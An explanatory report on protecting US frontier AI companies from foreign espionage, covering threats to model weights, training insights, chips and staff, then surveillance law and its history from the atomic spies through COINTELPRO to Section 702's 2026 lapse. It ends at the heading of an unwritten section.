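# Counterintelligence for AI programs in open societies: legal powers, agencies, companies and civil liberties

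## What counterintelligence for AI protects, and why openness makes it hard

Counterintelligence means identifying, deterring, disrupting or exploiting the activities of foreign intelligence services. For most of the twentieth century it protected things that governments owned, such as codes, war plans and weapon designs. With artificial intelligence, much of what needs protecting belongs to private companies. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. They hire from all over the world, publish some of their research and sell access to their models to millions of customers. A foreign service that wants what they have can break into their networks, recruit their staff or sometimes just open an account.

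A democracy has trouble countering espionage against AI companies, partly because wiretaps, informants and background checks are used on its own residents, most of whom are not spies. Employees also move between jobs and talk freely about their work, which helps make the companies good at research but lets spies get close. Most of the targets are in the United States, and so are most of the statutes, court cases and public arguments about how to protect them.

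### Counterintelligence and the fields next to it

The US government has two official definitions of counterintelligence. Executive Order 12333 is the main presidential order governing the intelligence agencies. As the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* (2018) quotes it, counterintelligence means information and activities to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against espionage", sabotage and other hostile work on behalf of foreign powers. Congress's definition, in the United States Code's *§3003. Definitions* (2023), is narrower, because it limits the purpose to "to protect against" such activities. The difference matters in practice because deceiving or exploiting opponents usually means letting them keep operating for a while, which the word "protect" does not suggest.

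Cybersecurity protects systems against any intruder, so an engineer who patches a server has done the job even if she never learns who was trying to get in. Counterintelligence officers want to know who it was and what he was after, and they also have to worry about approaches that involve no computer, such as a lunch invitation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) found no consensus within the government on whether cyber threats fall under counterintelligence, CyberScoop reported.

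Law enforcement normally aims for a verdict, but counterintelligence can succeed without prosecuting anyone. Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote after serving as the FBI's general counsel, listed other options: turning a foreign service's recruit into a double agent, expelling diplomats, supporting sanctions, exposing an operation publicly, or warning the person a service has targeted. One commentator, quoted in the House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025), called every high-profile arrest "a success following failure", since the service had already recruited someone by then. That is a little harsh on the FBI, because a conviction may deter the next recruit, but it is a good reason not to judge counterintelligence by the number of convictions.

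Export control restricts what sellers may ship and to whom. It works much better on exporters who apply for a licence than on buyers who hide behind a shell company. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith argued that the boundary between export control and counterintelligence has disappeared for advanced chips: "This is where export control becomes counterintelligence". He added that the bureaucratic label matters less than the outcome. That may be true for an agency trying to stop a shipment, but the label matters a good deal to the people being investigated or refused a sale, because each field has its own legal powers and limits. A licensing officer can refuse a sale without suspecting anyone of spying, while an FBI agent normally needs a judge's approval to tap a phone inside the country.

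### What a foreign service may want from an AI program

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run it. A 2024 report by RAND, a policy research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief gets the product of all the data, computing and research that went into them. An outsider can break into a company's servers and copy the files, or get an insider with access to copy them. The company at least knows what to guard, since the weights are files on known machines.

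Algorithmic insights, the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models well, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model he builds afterwards, provided he has the chips and engineers to use it. Linwei Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information from Google, but some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

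Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways of obtaining insights, in nine categories, and asked specialists to rate how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. Some, including exploiting exposed passwords and talking to former employees, looked feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Participants worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting people or drawing information out of them. The exercise collected the informed judgments of 20 experts about what could happen and did not measure how often it does.

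Counterintelligence for AI also has to protect chips and data centers. Buyers whom US rules bar from the best AI chips can smuggle them through distributors and freight forwarders, or rent them remotely in an overseas data center. An intelligence service can also target chip designs and the manufacturing knowledge behind them. Feith also raised the possibility of sabotage. In July 2026 a routine transmission fault in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch from the grid to backup power, and voltage swung as far away as Chicago. He worries that foreign-made power equipment with remote access would let an adversary cause the same kind of disruption deliberately.

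Employees have knowledge and access that a foreign intelligence service may want. The service can befriend, bribe or blackmail them, or place its own candidate among the job applicants. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of this, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over an alleged scheme to watch employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the military. He allegedly tried to photograph employees' screens in coffee shops, followed one woman for nearly 30 miles, and kept a notebook with ten home addresses and notes on employees' strengths and weaknesses, according to Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*. People outside AI companies are also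 targets. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that the hackers posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts.

Counterintelligence also has to protect access to a model. A foreign group can open accounts under false names or through resellers and use the model for hacking or analysis that the provider would have refused to support. It can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In April 2026 the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Neither kind of misuse requires stealing the model's weights, and each request may look like ordinary customer use.

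These routes overlap, since an adversary may get the weights by recruiting an engineer. But protecting one asset can do almost nothing to protect another. A company could secure its weights and still lose its training method if an employee describes it in casual conversation at a conference.

### Identify, deter, disrupt, exploit

Official strategies divide counterintelligence work in different ways. The U.S. Government's *National Counterintelligence Strategy of the United States of America 2016* (2016) lists "identify, detect, exploit, disrupt, and neutralize", while the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2024) puts more weight on anticipating and deterring threats. Four functions cover most of the work.

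Identifying means finding out who is working for a foreign service and what they want. In 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, said she came from a small town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something was off and reported her, and was eventually told that she was most likely a spy. In this case, the engineer and a corporate security team did the identifying. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarised the story from a New York Times investigation.

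Deterrence means making an operation look not worth the effort or too likely to fail. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, wrote that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the company's top AI lab. It is very hard to know whether any of this deters a determined intelligence service, because nobody outside the service hears about the operations it calls off.

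Disruption means stopping an operation already under way. The charges against D'iu are an example, if the allegations hold up. An earlier police report had apparently done much less; by Durns's account, he only changed his car and phone number. Closing a network of fake accounts would also be disruption, and a company can do that without the government.

Exploiting an opponent's operation means turning it to one's own use, and companies are less likely to think of this than of any other counterintelligence function. Suppose a foreign officer approaches an engineer, who agrees to keep meeting him under FBI direction and hands over training recipes that look plausible but do not work. The FBI learns from the officer's questions what his superiors lack, and they waste months of computing on a bad recipe. But the operation has to continue, and a company's lawyers will usually want a suspected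 spy out of the building the same day, while an agency may prefer to watch him for a year. Baker described the choice of whether, when and how to disrupt as one of the hard ones even inside government, where everyone involved has the same employer.

### From government laboratories to company offices

During the Cold War, much of the most sensitive US technology was in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly well-defined group of defense contractors. The government owned the secrets or paid for them, and it could decide who saw them. Feith contrasts this with today's AI companies, whose employees travel, change jobs, publish, and work with contractors and cloud providers. Government control did not guarantee security. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, despite its guarded and remote sites. But the government had authority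 over the places where the work was done, which it does not have over an AI company's office in San Francisco.

The US government also knows less about what happens at AI companies than at contractors that hold security clearances. Those contractors report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which identified roughly 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, according to IANS. That number covers cleared contractors and universities, so it doesn't measure how often spies approach AI companies. The public evidence about AI companies is mostly individual cases and impressions, such as a Google security employee's estimate that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year. The problem is worse for start-ups because, as Feith pointed out, a small firm can become strategically important within months, and Washington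 has no systematic way of noticing before a foreign intelligence service does.

Openness exposes secrets, but it also helps produce them. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Winton and Jarvie for *China's spy network in the Golden State* that Silicon Valley attracts Chinese intelligence partly because it offers access to innovations "at their earliest stages", before anyone has thought to protect them. Yet even Feith, who wants much tighter protection, says openness helps drive American innovation. Researchers can move between companies, collaborate across borders and build on each other's published work, and people who could work anywhere choose places that let them do so. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is probably the best example. Google researchers published it in 2017, which left both Chinese laboratories and the American companies that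 now lead the field free to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues try to describe how greater secrecy would burden AI companies. The strongest protections they set out would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to strain daily work more than protecting weights would, because the secrets are spread across people and conversations. They leave each company to decide whether the protection is worth the burden, and they treat the question of which insights should spread at all as contested.

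Some of the burden would fall on engineers of Chinese descent. Winton and Jarvie also reported that some experts think California's large Chinese population makes it easier for spies to blend in. That may be right, but it could easily lead to suspecting engineers because of their ancestry, which would be unjust and would also drive away the talent that the policy is meant to protect. The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence*, an opinion piece that favours a much larger counterintelligence effort, warned against such suspicion and noted that Beijing often blackmails and coerces people in the diaspora. An engineer may therefore need protection from both a foreign intelligence service and his own government's mistakes.

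### The US agencies and three open questions

Six US bodies come up again and again.

- The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and can also make arrests.
- The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) coordinates the effort across government, under the Director of National Intelligence, and works with companies and universities.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and houses the AI Security Center, which works with companies on protecting AI systems.
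- The CIA spies abroad, including on the foreign services that send spies to America.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people for clearances and oversees security at contractors that handle classified material.
- The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and other controlled technology.

Most disputes about protecting AI come down to which powers the government should have, who should hold them, and what duties companies should carry.

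The powers are intrusive, and officials use them mostly at home. Baker's list includes electronic surveillance, secret searches and undercover work, and he conceded that these invariably affect the rights of Americans, however careful officials are. He attributed the many rules governing these powers to past abuses, including the FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King Jr.

People disagree about who should hold counterintelligence powers, partly over capacity, because legal powers help little if nobody is free to use them. The FBI has cut its counterintelligence squads as its leaders shifted their attention to violent crime and immigration, according to Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*.

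So far, the government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate on security rather than requiring them to. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. This help may include threat intelligence, joint security tests and assistance with vetting staff. The partnership clause sets no penalty for a company that declines. Feith would have the government give frontier AI companies classified threat intelligence and help with vetting and investigations, but would also require them to meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, third-party security and incident response. He also wants counterintelligence built into any federal framework for frontier AI. Start-ups whose technology has just become strategically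 important would be offered help such as voluntary security assessments, and stronger obligations could follow if they receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

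## Atomic spies, domestic spying scandals and surveillance law, from 1942

The US Army took over the atomic bomb program in 1942 and tried to keep all of it secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what his job required. Investigators checked backgrounds, counterintelligence agents followed some employees, and censors read the mail leaving Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Soviet intelligence still had at least four sources at the laboratory.

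### How the atomic spies got in

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, was already passing secrets to Moscow when he reached the United States with the British scientific mission in late 1943. American investigators had not vetted him, because Groves's office trusted Britain's assurance that the mission's members were reliable. MI5, Britain's security service, had reports of his communism on file but accepted the risk because Britain needed physicists.

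Compartmentalization did not stop Fuchs either, partly because the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to relax it at Los Alamos. Scientists there discussed the whole problem together because they were expected to solve it faster that way, and they probably did. But Fuchs took part in these discussions, and in June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier named Harry Gold a description of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions.

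Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. On leave in New York in October 1944, he sought out a Soviet contact and offered his help, because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. He told the Soviets about implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, saw much less of the work. He passed rough sketches of molds for the explosive charges to a network run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and the Soviets could check them against what the physicists had sent. Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York, so a ban on foreign-born staff would have missed them while excluding Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe.

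Codebreakers exposed the spies years too late to stop them. The Soviets encrypted messages with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a cipher unbreakable if nobody uses a sheet twice. In 1942, under wartime pressure, the Soviet manufacturer printed thousands of duplicate sheets. US Army analysts, in a program later named Venona, found messages that shared a sheet and slowly worked out parts of the text. In 1949 a message from 1944 led them to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. Investigators then found Gold and, through him, Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. The government executed Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in 1953. Greenglass later admitted giving false testimony against her.

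Hall never stood trial. A decrypted message gave his real name, but he admitted nothing when FBI agents questioned him in 1951, and the government would not reveal the Venona codebreaking program in court. Moscow had already learned of the program from its own agents, so the secrecy mostly kept it from Americans, who found out in 1995.

### What the espionage was worth

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without intelligence from the American project by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

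These are educated guesses about how the Soviet program would have gone without espionage. They also leave out uranium, which the program badly lacked and spies could not supply. Its chief, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly credited uranium ore and oxide seized in Germany with saving about a year. Espionage may therefore have saved only a little more time than the seized uranium did.

### Qian Xuesen and the cost of suspicion

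Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the US military on rockets during the war. In June 1950 the government revoked his security clearance. The FBI alleged that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to return to China, officials detained him for two weeks, then kept him in the country under surveillance for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date.

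Qian left for China in September 1955, as Washington was negotiating the return of Americans held there, and went on to lead China's missile program. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew him, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". No prosecutor ever charged Qian with spying, and his biographer Iris Chang found no proof that he had been a communist. His contribution to Chinese missiles is about as hard to measure as Fuchs's to the Soviet bomb, because the Soviet Union also gave China missiles and engineers in the late 1950s. But the United States lost one of its best rocket scientists to a rival, and no foreign service had to recruit anyone. Critics of later prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists often cite his case.

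### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

The FBI had developed methods for use against Soviet agents, and in 1956 it began using them against the Communist Party of the United States in a program called COINTELPRO, for "counterintelligence program". The FBI had some reason to start there, since Moscow funded the party and had recruited spies from it. But it went on to target socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organizations and the student left, most of which had no link to a foreign intelligence service. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired, and spread false rumors that activists were informers.

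The FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King Jr. shows how a counterintelligence inquiry could spread beyond its original target. The bureau believed that one of King's advisers, Stanley Levison, had secret Communist ties, and used this to justify tapping Levison's phone and then King's. In late 1964 it mailed King recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself.

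In 1971, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and gave newspapers the first documents to expose COINTELPRO. A Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated in 1975 and 1976, documented more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions and concluded that many of the techniques "would be intolerable in a democratic society" even against violent targets. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work, told the committee that the bureau used the same methods on domestic targets as on Soviet agents and "did not differentiate" between them.

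The committee also found that three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for about 30 years without a court order. The companies cooperated out of patriotism and because officials had given them some reassurance. Their customers had no way of knowing. This precedent is relevant now that agencies want AI companies to share information voluntarily.

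### FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the FBI's guidelines

The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but it left open what rule applies to foreign powers. Congress addressed that question in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which put national security wiretaps inside the country under a special court. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the phone, account or place in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

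Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer at an AI company of passing training methods to a Chinese intelligence officer. To wiretap her under FISA if she is a US person (roughly, a citizen, lawful permanent resident or US organization), the FBI has to show probable cause that she is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power in a way that involves or may involve a crime. The test is looser for a visiting foreign national. An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a specific crime, and the target usually learns about it afterwards, whereas a FISA target usually never learns of the surveillance unless prosecutors use the evidence.

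FISA also bars the court from treating a US person as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. The engineer's talk at a Beijing conference, or her blog post in favor of publishing model weights, could not justify a wiretap on its own. The government could still cite either one alongside other evidence, which is reasonable if she met the officer at the conference but troubling if the other evidence is thin. The judge hears only the government's side. The court approved all four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

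FISA covers only some kinds of surveillance. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of what intelligence agencies do abroad and sets the general rules for handling information about US persons. Agencies must follow procedures approved by the Attorney General and use the least intrusive technique feasible within the United States or against US persons abroad. No judge approves individual targets under the order, and outsiders know little about how it works in practice. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, planned to publish a report on the order by the end of 2016 but missed that date, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

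The Attorney General's guidelines matter more than either for the FBI's daily domestic work. Edward Levi issued the first set in 1976 in response to the scandals, and Michael Mukasey consolidated and loosened them in 2008. The 2008 version has three levels.

| Level | What agents need in order to start | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose, such as detecting espionage, but no particular evidence | Search public and government records, interview people, use informants, watch someone in public, and subpoena the subscriber details of a phone or email account |
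| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a crime or national security threat may exist | All of the above, plus undercover work and demands for phone and financial records, but no wiretap or search that requires a judge's order |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat | Every lawful method, including FISA wiretaps and secret searches if the court approves |

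Agents can therefore open an assessment of the engineer before anyone has accused her of wrongdoing. They may not do so only to monitor her political speech, and the FBI's internal manual prohibits acting only on ethnicity or national origin. Counterintelligence often begins with little evidence, such as an odd approach at a gym, and agents who needed firm evidence before asking questions would seldom get any. But an informant or a visit to a colleague can harm the person being assessed long before a judge reviews anything.

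Agencies can also avoid some of these limits by buying data. In House testimony, Laperruque (2025), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, described a "data broker loophole" that lets the government buy sensitive records it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### Section 702, step by step

FISA's individual orders suited an age when a foreign target's calls mostly stayed abroad. By the 2000s a foreign officer's email might sit on a server in California, where reading it required a judge's approval. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration collected such messages under a secret presidential program. Congress put collection of this kind on a statutory footing in 2007 and then, in 2008, added Section 702 to FISA, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated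 Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the categories of intelligence they want. There are four: foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, weapons proliferation, and international drug trafficking.
2. The FISA court reviews the certifications together with the rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about US persons. It can demand changes, and its approval lasts up to a year.
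3. Analysts choose targets one by one, without going back to the court. Each must be a non-US person, reasonably believed to be abroad, and likely to have information in an approved category.
4. The government sends written directives to US communications companies, which must hand over messages to or from the target's email address, phone number or other identifier.
5. The NSA and the FBI collect the data. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can also search parts of it, and the FBI can see raw data on only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its open full investigations.

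None of the four categories is specifically for technology theft, but a Chinese intelligence officer who recruits engineers would fit under foreign governments, and PCLOB notes that hackers can fall under any of the four. If the officer writes to an engineer in San Francisco, the government gets her messages with him but not the rest of her mail. It is not allowed to target him as a pretext for reading her messages.

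Much like Venona, Section 702 surveillance finds foreign spies' contacts by reading the spies' messages, but it produces results quickly enough to act on and does not depend on a misprinted codebook. PCLOB reports that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained NSA information from Section 702. Analysts therefore rely on it heavily, although the figure does not measure how many of those articles would have been much poorer without it.

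### Searching the data for Americans

Once the officer's messages are in a database, an FBI agent can search them for the engineer's name. The government argues that this requires no warrant because it collected the data lawfully and a search obtains nothing new. Critics reply that it could collect the data without a warrant only because the targets were foreigners abroad, so searching it for an American gets around the protection she would normally have. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls these "backdoor searches" and says the agencies run them routinely.

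Courts have not settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to Americans' messages that are collected incidentally. Three federal appeals courts have upheld the collection, PCLOB notes, but in a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that searching for the messages afterwards without a warrant had violated the amendment. A warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie in 2024, according to Proton, a privacy software company.

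The rules already require that a search aim at foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts, and avoid pulling up unnecessary material. FBI employees often broke them. The bureau has admitted improper searches for people connected with the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and for people arrested at the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). As under COINTELPRO, some of the targets were people at protests, though COINTELPRO's methods were much worse.

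In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). Among them were requirements for prior approval of FBI searches on US persons and an audit of every one. These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Justice Department auditors found 98.66% of them compliant in the first year. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. PCLOB's staff praise the reforms but worry that agents now avoid useful searches because of the paperwork and because they fear being punished for a mistake.

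The totals may also omit some searches. In March 2026 the FISA court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. PCLOB's staff had judged that an earlier FBI filter posed minimal privacy risk because its results largely overlapped with searches that agents had already run. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog sympathetic to the report, adds that the FBI now records use of the tool as if it were several separate searches. The government has not published the court's opinion, and its own 180-day limit for reviewing such rulings passed on September 13. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses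 the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Until the opinion is published, nobody outside government can tell whether the filters were a minor technical problem or a way to keep searches out of the totals.

The searches can help protect AI companies. A "US person" in these statistics is often a company, and the search term may identify a piece of infrastructure. An analyst might search for an AI laboratory's name to find out whether foreign hackers are discussing its servers, and then warn it. A strict warrant rule would suit that case badly because a victim has done nothing to give a judge probable cause. But the warrant amendment that failed on a tied vote in 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, consent and known cyberattack signatures. Under it, a company could consent to a search, and the warrant requirement would still protect an engineer whose name came up.

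### The 2024 definition and data centers

Section 702 works only if the government can compel a company to help. The original law generally covered a communications provider only if it had access to the communications themselves. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company fell outside the law's definition of a provider, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The public rulings omit the company's name and business, but The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned data centers.

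Congress responded in 2024 by expanding the definition of a provider to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or could be used to do so. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. It also added a provider's "custodians" to the officers, employees and agents who can receive a directive. Read literally, the new wording covers a data center's landlord, and possibly the contractor who maintains the machines.

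The Justice Department promised Congress that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the 2022 case, and it has told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. Opponents had warned of directives to small businesses, but there is no public evidence of any. The limit is in letters from officials, two of whom have since left office, and not in the statute, so a later Attorney General could read the wording more widely without asking Congress. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and require warrants.

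An AI company that runs a public chatbot probably already fell within the old definition, as a provider of communications or remote computing. The new wording matters more for the companies that run the buildings and cloud services it depends on. In principle, the government could get a foreign customer's traffic from a data center operator, and the AI company might never know. That could help catch hackers who rent American servers. It could also deter foreign customers, and it would be awkward for a company that has promised them that only its own staff can see their prompts. No public ruling says how Section 702 applies to conversations with an AI model. Section 702's ban on targeting US persons would limit its use against a foreign group that operates through a Delaware shell company, unless the government could show that the shell was itself a foreign power.

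### An expired law that still operates

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then by 45, with the House approving the second extension 261–111, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate would not take it up. Talks then broke down over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 expired on June 12, its first lapse since Congress enacted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

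Collection has continued because the FISA court approved another year of it in March and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. Sledge (2026) gives that date as March 17, 2027, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still obey directives and are still protected from lawsuits. Some lawmakers feared that a company would go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime, but McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could avoid (Michigan Public, 2026).

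After March the government would generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages it wants from a US company. Section 702 covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and preparing applications for even a fraction of them would take an enormous staff. A Chinese intelligence officer would easily qualify as a foreign agent, but others would not. A freight forwarder in Malaysia, for example, is not a foreign agent just because he knows where smuggled AI chips went. Under Section 702 he could be a target if his information fell within a certified category. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue, and in June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to prepare another executive order, if necessary, to cover the gap.

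By late November Congress had still not renewed the law. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrives in January, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to do so through the annual defense bill. Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. He has good reason to wait, since his party will control both houses, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) lists three bills that would renew the program with reforms. Both sides can use the March deadline as leverage.

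### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) should have five members and needs three for a quorum. In early 2025 President Trump removed its Democrats, including Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit suspended that order on July 1 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It later put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In November 2026, James was still urging the court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

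Even a court victory for LeBlanc would now leave the board without a quorum, since he and Williams would be its only members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's reinstatement order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) allowed Felten to serve until January 29, 2026, at the latest, because his term had already ended. To restore a quorum, the president would have to nominate another member and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

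Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, but staff can continue those that a full board approved, according to The Record. The board issued its April 2026 report on Section 702 this way, under a policy from October 2024. Williams has argued that the policy puts the board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum. The report contains a lot of useful detail, including the rise in sensitive searches, which reflects poorly on the FBI. But there was no second member to dissent, and critics dismissed the report as one person's view. The board can still publish statistics and explain procedures, but it cannot decide to investigate a new subject, such as how the government uses its new power over data centers, unless that falls within a project already under way.

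Some senators want to narrow the agencies' domestic role by statute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes provisions that would deny the Director of National Intelligence police and subpoena powers, limit the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to work connected to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and bar that office from collecting information on US persons. These limits follow the line the Church Committee drew between pursuing foreign spies and monitoring domestic politics, although the FBI, which crossed it most often, would keep its powers.

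### How far the atomic analogy goes

The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was inside the Manhattan Project by the end of 1943, but America's nuclear monopoly lasted until August 1949. The Soviet Union had a good description of the bomb for four of those years and spent them finding uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Feith therefore overstated the effect of spying when he told the House Intelligence Committee that the monopoly lasted only as long as it took Soviet spies to penetrate the project.

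Chips now play a role similar to uranium's. A stolen training method is of little use without enough of them, and Feith cites estimates that Huawei may produce only 1 or 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. But stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, and the thief can make as many copies as he likes.

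Stolen AI methods also become outdated faster than stolen bomb designs. The bomb that Fuchs described in 1945 was still worth building in 1949. If algorithms keep halving computing needs every eight months, four years would cut those needs 64-fold. A thief with old notes would be far behind, and would need a source who kept reporting. Catching a spy late is therefore more useful than it was with Fuchs, who had handed over the main design years before anyone suspected him.

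The Army could not keep everything about the Manhattan Project secret, and AI companies can't hide everything either. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that showed which general approaches had worked. AI companies reveal similar information whenever they release a model. They also let strangers use the model, a security concern the Manhattan Project did not have.

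The insider problem has changed least. Fuchs and Hall acted out of conviction, had legitimate access, and worked with colleagues who had good reasons to talk to them. The same could be true of someone at an AI company who thinks that no single country should control the technology. But the government has much less authority over such a person than it had at Los Alamos, where Groves's censors could open any outgoing letter. An FBI agent now needs a judge's approval to read an AI engineer's mail. Even at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Hall evaded the censors by handing their reports to couriers in person.

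## The law of economic espionage, from the 1996 Act to the bills of 2026

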